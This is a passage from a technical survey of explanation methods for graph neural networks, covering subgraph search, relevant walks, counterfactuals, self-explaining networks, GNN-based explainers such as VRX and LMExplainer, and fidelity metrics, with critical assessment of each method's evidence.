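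SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search to find the best subgraph. Each of its 20 runs starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, along with the node's edges, until the subgraph is small enough. If a removal disconnects the graph, SubgraphX keeps the largest connected piece. At each step, it chooses which node to remove based on how well earlier runs scored after the same removal and how rarely they tried it. The explanation is the highest-scoring subgraph that any run ends with.

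Exact Shapley values take too long to compute, because the number of possible teams doubles with every extra player. SubgraphX therefore limits the players to nodes close enough to exchange messages with the subgraph, and averages over 100 randomly drawn teams. It keeps the edges of nodes missing from a team but sets their features to zero, because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure. In a molecule, the GNN then receives atoms with no feature values, which are as unlike its training data as half-bonds are.

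On 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms, SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule. It took 865 seconds without the restriction to nearby nodes, and more than ten hours without the random sampling. GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds, and PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. SubgraphX was slower, but removing its explanation lowered the GNN's output by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. This comparison somewhat favours SubgraphX, because the drop on removal is one of the terms in the Shapley value it maximises, but a drop about three times as large is hard to attribute to that alone.

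In July 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed SeeExplainer, a faster method that divides the graph into groups of nodes before scoring anything. It picks the nodes with the most edges as centres and assigns every other node to one of them. It then keeps splitting each group in two as long as the halves' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the group's own ratio. A nitro group by itself has two edges and three nodes, a ratio of 0.67. Splitting off one oxygen leaves ratios of 0.5 and 0, so the group stays whole. SeeExplainer then deletes each group, and each edge between groups, and keeps those whose deletion lowers the GNN's output by more than deleting a single edge does on average.

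SeeExplainer had the best fidelity score (a numerical test of faithfulness) on all ten datasets and both types of GNN. For one GNN trained on MUTAG, it scored 64, compared with 41 for the runner-up and 1 for GNNExplainer. But the comparison left out SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, the two best-known methods that account for joint effects. It may also have been uneven, because larger subgraphs tend to score better on such tests and the explanations may have differed in size. The tests set the other methods' explanations to five different sizes, while SeeExplainer's score hardly changed across these settings because its threshold alone determines how much of the graph it keeps. SeeExplainer also groups edges without using the GNN, so the edges it groups are not necessarily the ones the GNN combines.

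### Following walks through the layers

A subgraph shows which edges matter together but not how the GNN used them. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, score walks instead. A walk is a route that information takes through the GNN, given as the node where it starts and the node it reaches after each layer, which may be the same node as before.

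In the earlier hydrogen cyanide example (H–C–N), hydrogen ended at 5.25 after two rounds, each of which added half of an atom's old value to half the sum of its neighbours' values. Schnake and colleagues' method, GNN-LRP, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide this number backwards, one layer at a time. In the second round, 1.75 of the 5.25 came from hydrogen itself and 3.5 from carbon. Carbon's value after the first round was 7, of which 0.5 had come from hydrogen, 3 from carbon and 3.5 from nitrogen. Carbon's 3.5 is therefore divided in the same proportions, into 0.25, 1.5 and 1.75. Hydrogen's 1.75 is likewise divided according to the sources of hydrogen's value after the first round.

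| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| N → C → H | 1.75 |
| C → C → H | 1.5 |
| C → H → H | 1.5 |
| H → C → H | 0.25 |
| H → H → H | 0.25 |

The five numbers add up to 5.25. They also explain the earlier deletion results, because removing the C–N bond blocks only the first walk and removing the H–C bond blocks all but the last. Unlike a list of edges, the table shows that half of carbon's influence reached hydrogen in the first round and half in the second, and that nitrogen's influence needed both bonds.

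This GNN has no effective non-linear function, so the division is exact. In a real GNN, the rule for dividing each layer's output is partly a choice. GNN-LRP gives extra weight to positive contributions because plain gradients become noisy in deep networks. Schnake and colleagues tested GNN-LRP by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order that should raise the output fastest, and by removing nodes in the order that should change it least. GNN-LRP came first or joint first in every comparison except the one that added words to a sentence as nodes, where GNNExplainer did slightly better, at 20.23 against 20.05. The margins over GNNExplainer were mostly small, so the main reason to prefer walks is the extra detail.

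The drawback is that GNN-LRP needs a separate backward pass for each walk, and each extra layer multiplies the number of walks by roughly the number of nodes a message can come from. Hydrogen cyanide has 17 walks with two layers, 99 with four and 19,601 with ten.

*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) finds the most relevant walks without scoring them all. A walk's relevance is a product with one factor per step, so the most relevant walk through a given node must include the best continuation from that node. The search needs to store only one best continuation per node and layer, so computation grows in proportion to the network's depth.

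Some factors are negative, and two negative factors can multiply into a large positive relevance, so a search over single neurons has to rank walks by absolute value. The route-planning logic doesn't hold for whole nodes, because a node's relevance is a sum over its many neurons. Xiong and colleagues therefore replace certain neuron-by-neuron values with their average, which makes the node-level search approximate.

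On the small graphs of BA-2motifs, the approximate search found the top walk in 0.003 seconds and the top 1,000 walks in 2.6 seconds, while scoring every walk took 15.9 seconds. In a harder test, a four-layer GNN predicted who would be infected in a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people. Scoring every walk would have taken over 3,000 years, but the search found the top walk in 0.14 seconds. The five top-ranked walks included the true chain of infection in 94.22% of cases. The GNN predicted infections almost as well as the randomness of the simulation allows (82.5% against a maximum of 83.1%), so it had probably learned to follow such chains.

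The search is not guaranteed to be accurate. Xiong and colleagues compared its results with the full list of walks on ten graphs from each of four datasets. The results agreed well when positive contributions had enough extra weight and poorly when they had none.

### The smallest change that alters the prediction

A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input, usually the smallest that can be found, that would have led to a different prediction. The parts of the graph it changes may differ from a subgraph that suffices for the original prediction.

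For the molecule with two nitro groups, A and B, a GNN might predict "mutagenic" if at least one group has both its bonds. The smallest subgraph sufficient for that prediction is then the two bonds of one group, say A. Deleting those two bonds doesn't change the prediction, because B is still complete. The smallest change that alters the prediction is deleting one bond from each group. Both explanations are correct and contain two bonds, but they share only one.

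*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) adapted the edge mask to search for minimal changes. The method starts with every edge in place and lowers mask values to make the original prediction less likely, with a penalty for each deleted edge. It rounds the mask to 0s and 1s before each run of the GNN, so every edge is either present or absent. After up to 500 iterations, it returns the smallest set of deletions it found that changed the prediction. Unlike with GNNExplainer, the user doesn't have to choose the explanation's size.

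They tested it on three of the artificial graphs with planted shapes:

| | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in the planted shape | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Average number of edges deleted | 2.09 | 1.47 | 2.39 |
| Explanations that delete only edges of the shape | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Nodes with no counterfactual found | 21% | 7% | 39% |

A house has six edges, but deleting two or three was usually enough to stop the GNN from recognising it. When Lucic and colleagues instead deleted the six edges that GNNExplainer ranked highest on BA-Shapes, 82% of the predictions stayed the same. They point out that GNNExplainer wasn't designed for this task. Kakkad and colleagues describe a method called CF², which searches simultaneously for a subgraph that preserves the prediction and one whose removal changes it.

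The last row of the table shows that some predictions can't change unless something is added. If a GNN separates trees from graphs with rings, no deletion will turn a tree into a graph with a ring. CF-GNNExplainer can't add edges because it multiplies the mask by the adjacency matrix, so a missing edge stays at zero whatever its mask value. According to *ATEX-CF* (2026), methods that only delete edges still dominate research on counterfactuals, though several newer ones also add them.

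*Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its method, XPlore, adjusts the adjacency matrix, so it can add edges as well as delete them. It also multiplies each node feature by an adjustable factor. Two methods from 2025 had already gone beyond deletion. COMBINEX changes both features and structure, and C2Explainer lets users customise the mask. The next table gives the share of graphs for which De Sanctis and colleagues found a counterfactual as they allowed more kinds of change. The first dataset contains trees and graphs with rings, and the other three contain molecules.

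| | Deletions only (CF-GNNExplainer) | Additions too | Additions and feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and rings | 50.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 10.1% | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| AIDS | 0.1% | 0.3% | 30.3% |
| PROTEINS | 16.4% | 17.1% | 65.4% |

Adding edges solves the problem of trees and rings almost completely but hardly helps on AIDS and PROTEINS, where nearly all the gain comes from changing the features. That gain is harder to interpret, because the features in molecular data are often 0s and 1s that mark each atom's element, and multiplying a 1 by 0.7 gives a value that matches no element. XPlore doesn't enforce the rules of chemistry for edges either, and its changes are generally large. De Sanctis and colleagues defend the large changes by arguing that the altered graphs still resemble the originals by a measure of overall similarity, but part of the appeal of counterfactuals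 was that the changes were small.

A deeper problem is that a GNN's prediction may change only because the altered graph is unlike anything in its training data. De Sanctis and colleagues say that XPlore reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a model, exploit the same weakness. Lucic and colleagues distinguish explanations from attacks by intent, and offer as evidence that their deletions fell almost entirely within the planted shapes. *ATEX-CF* instead borrows attack strategies to decide which edges to add. An attack shows where the GNN is fragile, but a chemist who reads it as advice about molecules will be misled.

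### Networks that select their own subgraph

Unlike these post hoc methods, self-explaining networks select a subgraph themselves and predict from it. Miao, Liu and Li (2022) make the fullest case for this design in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. An ordinary GNN learns from whole graphs, so its output on a fragment is unreliable, and an explainer that relies on that output can go wrong. Miao, Liu and Li also found that post hoc explanations varied widely when they retrained the GNN from a different random start.

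On a set of mutagenic molecules, PGExplainer found good explanations in its first five to ten passes through the data. With further training, its loss kept falling but its explanations got worse, because it was fitting accidental patterns. Without known correct explanations to compare against, a user wouldn't know when to stop training.

Their own network, GSAT, computes a probability of keeping each edge, much as PGExplainer does, but trains this step together with the GNN. In every training step it drops edges at random according to these probabilities and predicts from what remains. It minimises

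$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y\mid G_S)\big]\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(G_S\mid G)\,\big\|\,Q(G_S)\big)$$

where $G$ is the full graph, $G_S$ the randomly thinned one and $Y$ the correct label. The first term is small when the thinned graph is enough to predict the label. The KL term measures how far the edge probabilities depart from a reference distribution $Q$, in which edges drop out at random. Making an edge reliable therefore carries a cost, which is worth paying only if the edge helps the prediction. The edges with probabilities near 1 are the explanation.

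GSAT doesn't need a limit on the explanation's size, which is useful in chemistry because the group that makes a molecule insoluble can be a single chlorine atom or a cluster of ten carbons. On eight datasets, it improved on the best earlier methods by up to 20% in matching the known explanations and up to 5% in prediction accuracy, so a GNN doesn't have to lose accuracy to be interpretable, though it usually does. However, using GSAT means training a different model, so a bank can't use it to find out why its existing GNN rejected an applicant.

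Such an explanation can be unfaithful even though the prediction comes from the selected subgraph, because the part of the network that selects the subgraph has access to the whole graph. It could infer the label from anything in the graph, then keep one harmless fragment for "mutagenic" and another for "safe". The predictor would only need to tell the fragments apart, and neither fragment would show the real reason for the prediction. Explanations based on attention weights may also be unfaithful. Miao and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the inputs with the highest weights didn't affect the output more than others did.

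Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several self-explaining networks and found shortcomings in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, examined ProtGNN and PGIB, two networks that base their predictions on learned typical patterns for each class, called prototypes. If the prototypes with the greatest weight drive the output, removing them should change it a lot and keeping only them should change it little. Liu and colleagues subtracted the second change from the first. On MUTAG the result was between 0.5 and −3.6 percentage points for ProtGNN and around −20 for PGIB. A negative number means that the GNN did better without its supposedly most important prototypes than with only those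 prototypes.

The test measures whether prototypes explain a whole class, whereas the original evaluations of ProtGNN and PGIB covered only single predictions. The prototypes may therefore still explain single predictions well. But the test shows that a pattern can have a large weight in the network's own explanation and still have little influence on the output.

Even a subgraph that the network really uses can be an incomplete explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that for some tasks the smallest subgraph that identifies the class has zero faithfulness, because a faithful explanation has to include every possible cause of the prediction. If a network selects only group A in the molecule with two nitro groups, that group is enough to predict the class, but removing it doesn't change the prediction because the other nitro group is still there.

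### Which question each explanation answers

These methods disagree partly because they answer different questions. The same molecule shows how far apart correct answers can be.

| Explanation | Question | Answer for the molecule with two nitro groups |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient subgraph | What is enough for this prediction? | Both bonds of A, or both bonds of B |
| Shapley value | How much does this part add, averaged over what else is present? | Half the output for A, half for B |
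| Relevant walks | By what route did information reach the output? | Routes from the oxygens through the nitrogens, in both groups |
| Counterfactual | What is the least that would have to change? | One bond of A and one bond of B |
| Self-selected subgraph | What did this network pass on to its predictor? | A, B or both, depending on training |

A chemist who wants a harmless version of the molecule needs the counterfactual, since removing only group A would waste a synthesis. A rejected loan applicant also needs to know what would have to change, although Lucic and colleagues warn that such changes are only candidates and may not be practical. An auditor checking whether a bank's GNN relies on something forbidden needs a method that finds every cause, because the smallest sufficient subgraph could show a lawful reason and leave out an unlawful one that would have led to the same decision.

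## Graph neural networks used as explainers, 2020 to 2025

A few researchers trained a GNN to produce explanations instead of using gradients, edge masks, Shapley values or relevant walks, which explain a GNN without a second one. The earliest of these explainers worked on other GNNs, whose inputs are already graphs. To explain image classifiers and language models, researchers first had to build a graph from each photograph or question.

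### Building a typical graph edge by edge

*XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) searches for the graph that a target GNN assigns most confidently to a chosen class. For image classifiers, researchers commonly find such an input by starting from random pixels and adjusting them by gradient descent until the class score is high. Graphs can't be adjusted gradually, and gradient descent can't take account of rules such as how many bonds an atom can form. XGNN therefore builds the graph one edge at a time, using a second GNN to choose each edge.

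Suppose the partial graph is two bonded carbon atoms. XGNN places one unattached atom of each permitted element beside them, and three message-passing layers compute a representation of every atom. A small neural network uses these representations to choose a starting atom in the partial molecule. A second network chooses the atom to connect it to, which can be either already in the molecule or unattached.

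XGNN trains this generator by reinforcement learning, which makes choices with a high reward more likely in future. The reward for the step that produces graph $G_{t+1}$ is

$$R_t = \Big[P(c \mid G_{t+1}) - \tfrac{1}{\ell}\Big] + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[P(c \mid G^{(j)}) - \tfrac{1}{\ell}\Big] + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

The first term is the target's probability for the chosen class $c$, minus the probability from random guessing among $\ell$ classes. The second averages the same quantity over $m = 10$ finished graphs $G^{(j)}$ that the generator grows from $G_{t+1}$, so an edge can still increase the reward if it raises the probability only after later edges are added. $R_{\text{rules}}$ is negative when an edge breaks a rule, for example by giving an atom too many bonds. If the total is negative, XGNN removes the edge.

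In one test, the target GNN classified graphs as cyclic or acyclic with 97.8% accuracy. The graphs XGNN generated for the cyclic class always contained a cycle, and those for the acyclic class never did. On MUTAG, the graphs for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and NO₂ groups, as a chemist would expect, while many of those for the non-mutagenic class contained chlorine. But when Yuan and colleagues started the generator from a chlorine atom, it also produced a graph that the target GNN classified as mutagenic.

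They suggest that this may expose a flaw in the target. It's also a reason for caution about the method, because a high-scoring graph shows only one way to reach that score. The first set contained too few graphs to conclude that the GNN treats chlorine as harmless. The generated graphs may not be possible compounds, since the only chemical rule was the limit on bonds per atom. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* adds that XGNN had been demonstrated only on classifying whole graphs, not nodes. Other whole-model methods followed from 2022.

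The generator is as opaque as any other neural network, but this does little harm because anyone can run the target model on the finished graph and check the score without knowing why the generator chose each edge.

### Predicting the results of deletion tests

Gem, the method of Lin and colleagues, explains single predictions. It starts without an explainer network, by deleting each edge $e$ of a training graph $G$ in turn and measuring how much the target's error grows:

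$$\Delta_e = L\big(y, f(G \setminus e)\big) - L\big(y, f(G)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the target GNN, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss used to train the target. Suppose the target gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the full graph and 0.3 without a certain bond. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, the loss rises from 0.11 to 1.20, so the bond scores about 1.1. Gem keeps the highest-scoring edges, subject to rules that suit the data, such as requiring the edges in a molecule to form one connected piece.

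These results become the training data for a second GNN. Its three message-passing layers turn each node $u$ into a list of 16 numbers, $z_u$. The mask value of the edge between $u$ and $v$ is $\sigma(z_u \cdot z_v)$, where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The value is close to 1 when this sum is large and positive. To explain a prediction about one node, Gem also labels every node with its distance from that node, which identifies the prediction to be explained.

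Lin and colleagues ran the target model on the explanations alone and counted how often it made the right prediction. The table gives the percentages for small and large explanations on two artificial graphs.

| | BA-Shapes, 5 edges | BA-Shapes, 9 edges | Tree-Cycles, 6 edges | Tree-Cycles, 10 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | 93.4 | 99.3 | 86.1 | 95.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 82.4 | 94.1 | 14.3 | 96.1 |
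| PGExplainer | 71.9 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 89.4 |

Lin and colleagues describe the first column as a 30% improvement over GNNExplainer, but its figures work out to 13% over GNNExplainer and 30% over PGExplainer. On two datasets of real molecules, Gem beat GNNExplainer in five of eight comparisons, often by small margins. Gem's advantage in speed is clearer. Once trained, it took 0.5 milliseconds per explanation on BA-Shapes, compared with 6.7 for PGExplainer and 265.2 for GNNExplainer.

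Gem uses a GNN to avoid computing deletion scores for each new graph. Lin and colleagues point out that when the correct label is available, the deletion scores can serve as the explanation directly. Computing them for a molecule with 20 bonds takes only 21 runs of the target model, so the GNN saves substantial computation mainly for large graphs or large numbers of predictions.

Unlike PGExplainer, which uses the target's own representations of the nodes, Gem receives only the graph and produces a mask for a new molecule without running the target. The drawback is that the mask only predicts what deletion tests would show, based on other molecules. Gem also learns to reproduce the near-zero scores that single-edge deletion gives to redundant parts, such as two nitro groups when either would be enough for the prediction. Because the scores in Gem's training data use the correct label, they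 measure support for that label even when the target predicted a different one.

### Turning a photograph into a graph of concepts

In *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues used a GNN to explain image classifiers. Their method, VRX, is meant to show why a classifier chose "fire engine" rather than "ambulance". Its main target was Xception, a network trained on ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs. The GNN is a surrogate, a second model that learns to copy the target's outputs so that people can study it instead.

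VRX first looks for visual concepts, or recurring parts of a class's images, such as a fire engine's ladder. It cuts images of the class into patches, uses Xception to convert each patch into 2,048 numbers, and groups patches with similar numbers. It then keeps the groups that matter most to the class score and stores the average of each. With only 50 images of ambulances, an earlier version of this procedure mostly picked out background. VRX therefore begins with Grad-CAM, a gradient heat map, and discards regions the map doesn't highlight.

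To explain a new photograph, VRX cuts it into patches and compares them with the stored averages. A patch counts as a ladder if its numbers are close enough to the stored average for ladders. (The paper's wording is "larger than a threshold", but a match needs a small distance.) The four main concepts of a class become the nodes of a graph, with 12 edges, one in each direction between every pair. Each edge carries the positions of its two concepts in the photograph, and a concept that VRX can't find gets placeholder values. VRX builds one graph for every class under consideration, so a photograph of a fire engine also yields an ambulance graph and a school bus graph.

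The surrogate runs three rounds of message passing on each graph:

$$f_i^{\text{new}} = W_1 f_i + \sum_{j} W_3 \big[\, e^{c}_{ji} W_2 f_j \,,\; p_{ji} \,\big]$$

Here $f_i$ is the representation of concept $i$, $p_{ji}$ holds the position features of the edge from $j$ to $i$, and square brackets concatenate two vectors. The matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are trainable, as is the scalar $e^{c}_{ji}$, which represents how much concept $i$ depends on concept $j$ in class $c$. After the last round, each concept has 32 numbers and each edge has 5, for a total of 188 per graph. A final layer combines the numbers from all the graphs into one score per class.

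Training makes the surrogate's output match Xception's by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \big\lVert\, \sigma(\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{h})) - \sigma(\mathcal{F}(I)) \,\big\rVert_1$$

where $\mathcal{F}(I)$ is Xception's output for image $I$, $\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{h})$ is the surrogate's output for the concept graphs $\mathbf{h}$ of that image, and $\sigma$ puts both on the same scale. The double bars add up the absolute differences over the classes. If Xception gives "fire engine", "ambulance" and "school bus" 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.2. The correct label plays no part, so the surrogate should copy Xception's mistakes as well. As Ge and colleagues set out in their supplement, they used 400 training images and 900 test images per class.

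The last step uses gradients. VRX computes how quickly a class score $y^c$ changes with each number in a graph's final representation $g_i$, multiplies each gradient by the number itself, and adds up the products:

$$s_i = \Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial g_i}\Big)^{\!\top} g_i$$

The products for each concept or edge give its contribution, positive or negative. In a correctly classified photograph of a fire engine, the grill, bumper, wheel and ladder, and their positions, all counted towards "fire engine". When Xception misclassified another fire engine as an ambulance, the wheels and one other concept counted against "fire engine" and towards "ambulance".

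### Matching outputs and matching reasons

A surrogate can make the same predictions as its target but rely on different features. Suppose Xception recognises fire engines by their red paint and the surrogate relies on the ladder. If every fire engine in the data is red and has a ladder, their predictions always match, and VRX wrongly attributes Xception's predictions to the ladder.

Two features of VRX make this less likely. The surrogate works with numbers that Xception computed from the patches, so it can't process the image in a completely different way. During training, VRX also hides one concept at random in each image, so the surrogate has to match Xception's response to incomplete objects, such as a fire engine without its ladder. But the explanation can include only the chosen concepts, even if Xception relies heavily on something else. VRX also doesn't explain how Xception turns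 pixels into those 2,048 numbers, which is most of Xception's computation. The surrogate never receives Xception's weights. GNNs that take another network's weights as input appeared from 2023 onward.

VRX's surrogate is also a neural network, so people can't read it directly. For this reason, the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) files VRX under "complex models", beside a simpler surrogate in which a concept's contribution is a ratio of two quantities the model already computes. VRX needs gradients to interpret its surrogate, and gradients could also be applied directly to Xception. The advantage of using the surrogate is that its gradients describe concepts such as wheels and ladders rather than pixels.

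Even these scores are hard to interpret. The surrogate's final layer is linear, so the products in the last formula add up to the class score, apart from a constant. But each product uses a concept's representation after three rounds of message passing. Every concept has an edge to every other, so the representation of "wheel" also contains information about the ladder.

One of Ge and colleagues' own examples fits this worry. They took an ambulance image that Xception had classified correctly and replaced its second concept with a worse patch from another ambulance image. The ambulance score fell in both models, as it should. VRX attributed the drop to the second concept but also to the first, which had not changed, and Ge and colleagues count this as a correct explanation.

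### Repairing misclassified images

The best evidence against these doubts comes from an experiment on Xception itself. Ge and colleagues collected 119 images that Xception had misclassified. In each, they used VRX to find the concepts that counted against the right class, replaced them with high-scoring patches from other images of that class, and ran Xception again. For comparison, they replaced the bad concepts with random patches, or replaced good concepts with equally good ones.

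| Edit to the 119 images | Still misclassified by Xception |
|---|---|
| Random patches in place of bad concepts | 117 |
| Good concepts swapped for other good ones | 115 |
| Edits guided by VRX | 5 |

The surrogate plays no part in the final classification, so agreement between the two models can't explain the result. Editing the parts VRX identified changed Xception's answer in 114 of 119 cases, which is much stronger evidence than a low training loss. The random patches show that covering those parts isn't enough to change the answer.

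However, the test lacks a comparison to show whether the GNN was necessary. Unlike both controls, the guided edits added strong new evidence for the right class. A convincing fire engine patch might also have corrected Xception if it had been put in a random place, or in a place chosen by a plain heat map. VRX also measures how far each patch is from the average concept before the GNN runs, and that distance alone might have identified the bad wheel. The experiment supports the whole procedure of finding a poor part and replacing it with a good one, but it is weaker evidence of how much the surrogate contributed.

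The results are even weaker evidence about relationships between concepts. VRX attributed 5 of the errors to concepts alone, 6 to relationships alone and 108 to both, so the results can hardly separate the two. In another example, Ge and colleagues moved a fire engine's wheels into the sky, and the scores for the relationships between the wheels and the other concepts fell. This shows that the surrogate responds to position, but not that Xception does. Many image classifiers are known to tolerate scrambled parts.

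### A diagnosis of missing viewpoints

Ge and colleagues tested relationships more directly with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on 1,000 images each of buses, tanks and other military vehicles, with each class shown in only one pose. On a test set that showed every class in all three poses, the classifier was right 50% of the time.

For most of the errors, VRX's explanations showed that the concepts supported the right class but the relationships between them counted against it. This suggested that the classifier had recognised the parts but not their arrangement from a new angle. Ge and colleagues then added 450 images of the military vehicles to the training set. Accuracy rose to 60% when the images were split equally among the three poses but stayed at 50% when all 450 showed the old pose, so the gain came from the variety of poses, not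 the amount of data.

The control is good, but the fault was easy to diagnose. The researchers had planted it, and anyone who looked at the training images would have suggested adding more poses. The experiment also can't show that the classifier represents relationships between parts. A vehicle seen from another side has differently shaped parts as well as a different arrangement of parts, and training on new poses helps with both.

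### After VRX

VRX could only reveal a classifier's faults, while later methods also used explanations to correct them. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* describes a system in which a person inspects and edits the concept graph for a whole class. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, one of the main concepts for "school bus" was a patch of foliage, probably because many of the buses in the training images stood in front of trees. The user can replace the foliage with a part of the bus. A new GNN learns from the edited graphs, and the original classifier then learns to copy the new GNN's outputs.

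He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*, measured the effect of editing the concepts for three aircraft carriers that a classifier often confused. For one ship, they replaced a background concept with the "island", the tower on the deck.

| Accuracy | Type 001 | Type 002 | Admiral Kuznetsov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
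| Retrained without edits | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Retrained with edits | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The middle row shows that retraining alone didn't improve the results. But each class had only 70 test images, so the gains are about four or five images per ship. A classifier that learns from a concept graph also may not have used one before. So the result shows that people can teach a classifier through these graphs, but it doesn't establish VRX's claim to describe what the classifier was already doing.

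By 2025, four of the same researchers had replaced the GNN with a linear surrogate. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) names VRX as a predecessor. Its surrogate scores an image against a list of concepts in words, such as "shade of purple" for flowers, and adds up the weighted scores. Anyone can read the weights, and setting a harmful concept's weight to zero removes it. Transferring these corrections to the original classifiers raised accuracy by 0.17 to 2.64 percentage points across three classifiers and five datasets.

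However, a linear layer can't represent the fact that a wheel matters only when it is beside a ladder. People can read the linear layer, but its inputs still depend on opaque models. A language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP, a large neural network trained on images and captions, scores how well each one fits the image.

Other methods avoid the gap between surrogate and target by using no surrogate. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes a learned graph of concepts part of the classifier. *Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with a network called G-CBM. An existing image network converts image patches into numbers, a mathematical decomposition finds recurring concepts in those numbers, and a GNN classifies the image from a graph with one node per concept. Because the GNN does the classifying, the way it uses the concepts is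 part of the model's own computation.

When built on ResNet-50, G-CBM was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on all four datasets, three of which consist of photographs of skin lesions. On the largest of these, its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.891 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.850 for a version with a linear layer in place of the GNN. When built on MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, G-CBM did worse than an ordinary MobileNet-V2 on all four datasets. Like the self-explaining GNNs, G-CBM can't explain a classifier that is already in use.

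G-CBM still needs gradients to rank concepts by importance. Hossain and colleagues tested the ranking by progressively setting concepts to zero, most important first, and averaging the model's output over the process. The average was 10 to 16 percentage points lower than with a random order, so the ranking is informative, though a random order is a modest standard to beat. The image network that produces the concept values remains unexplained.

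### From a graph to a written reason

Two other methods pass a GNN's results to a language model, which writes the explanation in sentences. Fluent text is easier to read than a concept graph, which makes the explanation more plausible but does not make it more faithful.

*LMExplainer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) aims to explain how language models answer multiple-choice questions. The method looks up entries related to the words of a question and its possible answers in ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday knowledge that links "library" to "reading", for example. It keeps the entries that the language model rates as most relevant. A GNN with attention weights processes the resulting graph, and a final network chooses an answer using the GNN's output and the language model's representation of the question. A second language model receives the answer and the nodes with the most attention,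 and writes an explanation of why the first model chose this answer and rejected the others.

The system learns from correct answers, whereas VRX's surrogate learns from its target's outputs. The system is therefore a new question-answering model that contains the original language model. With RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, it scored 77.3% on a test of common sense, about 7 points above fine-tuned language models without the graph. This gain in accuracy is a bad sign for explanation. On questions that only the combined system gets right, the language model alone would have given a different answer, so the written reasons can't describe how it reached that answer.

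Chen and colleagues evaluated LMExplainer's explanations on 20 questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, experts rated them 0.97 for understandability and 0.95 for trustworthiness, and 50 members of the public rated them 0.89 and 0.86. These scores measure plausibility. GPT-4 also scored faithfulness, but by comparison with an imagined language model that is always right, and its scores were much lower when the real model's answer was wrong. A faithful explanation should score equally well whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Chen and colleagues did not test whether removing a supposedly important concept changed the language model's answer, so LMExplainer offers plausible justifications but no direct evidence about the model's computation.

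*G-Refer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains a GNN that recommends products from a graph of who bought what. In its first steps, which explain the recommender itself, an edge mask much like GNNExplainer's finds the purchases that support a recommendation, and a route-finding algorithm joins them into short paths. For instance, one user watched *Iron Man*, and a second user watched both *Iron Man* and *Doctor Strange*, so the first might like *Doctor Strange*.

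The system then adds users and products with similar written descriptions, which it finds without using the recommender, and passes everything to a language model. The language model is instructed to "explain why the user would enjoy this item", which is a request for a justification. During fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce reference explanations from the dataset, even when the retrieved paths are irrelevant. Li and colleagues present this as protection against bad retrieval, but it also trains the model to write a good reason regardless of what the recommender did.

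In G-Refer's own evaluation, the text of its explanations depended little on the paths. On Yelp reviews, the explanations' similarity to the reference texts was 0.400 with the paths, 0.393 without them, and 0.388 without any information from the graph. Five researchers preferred G-Refer's explanations to those of an earlier system in more than 80% of cases on two of the three datasets. The text may satisfy a shopper, but a developer who wants to know why the recommender made a bad suggestion would do better to read the paths and ignore the text.

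## Testing whether explanations of graph neural networks are right, 2021 to 2026

Nearly every explainer described so far was published with a test in which it outperformed other explainers. Nobody knows for certain how a trained GNN reaches its predictions, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They either change the graph according to the explanation and measure how the GNN's output changes, or compare the explanation with a pattern they planted in the data. Since 2021, critics have found faults in both methods, and the largest comparisons have found different explainers to be best.

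### Removing the explanation, or keeping nothing else

Fidelity scores measure the GNN's response to a changed graph. Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the GNN gives its predicted class on the full graph $G$, and let $S$ be the explanation, a set of edges. The two usual scores are

$$\text{Fid}_+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}_- = f(G) - f(S)$$

Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of causing mutations. With the explanation removed, the probability falls to 0.30, so $\text{Fid}_+$ is 0.60. With only the explanation left, it is 0.85, so $\text{Fid}_-$ is 0.05. A good explanation has a high $\text{Fid}_+$, because the prediction depends on it, and a low $\text{Fid}_-$, because it is nearly enough by itself to produce the prediction.

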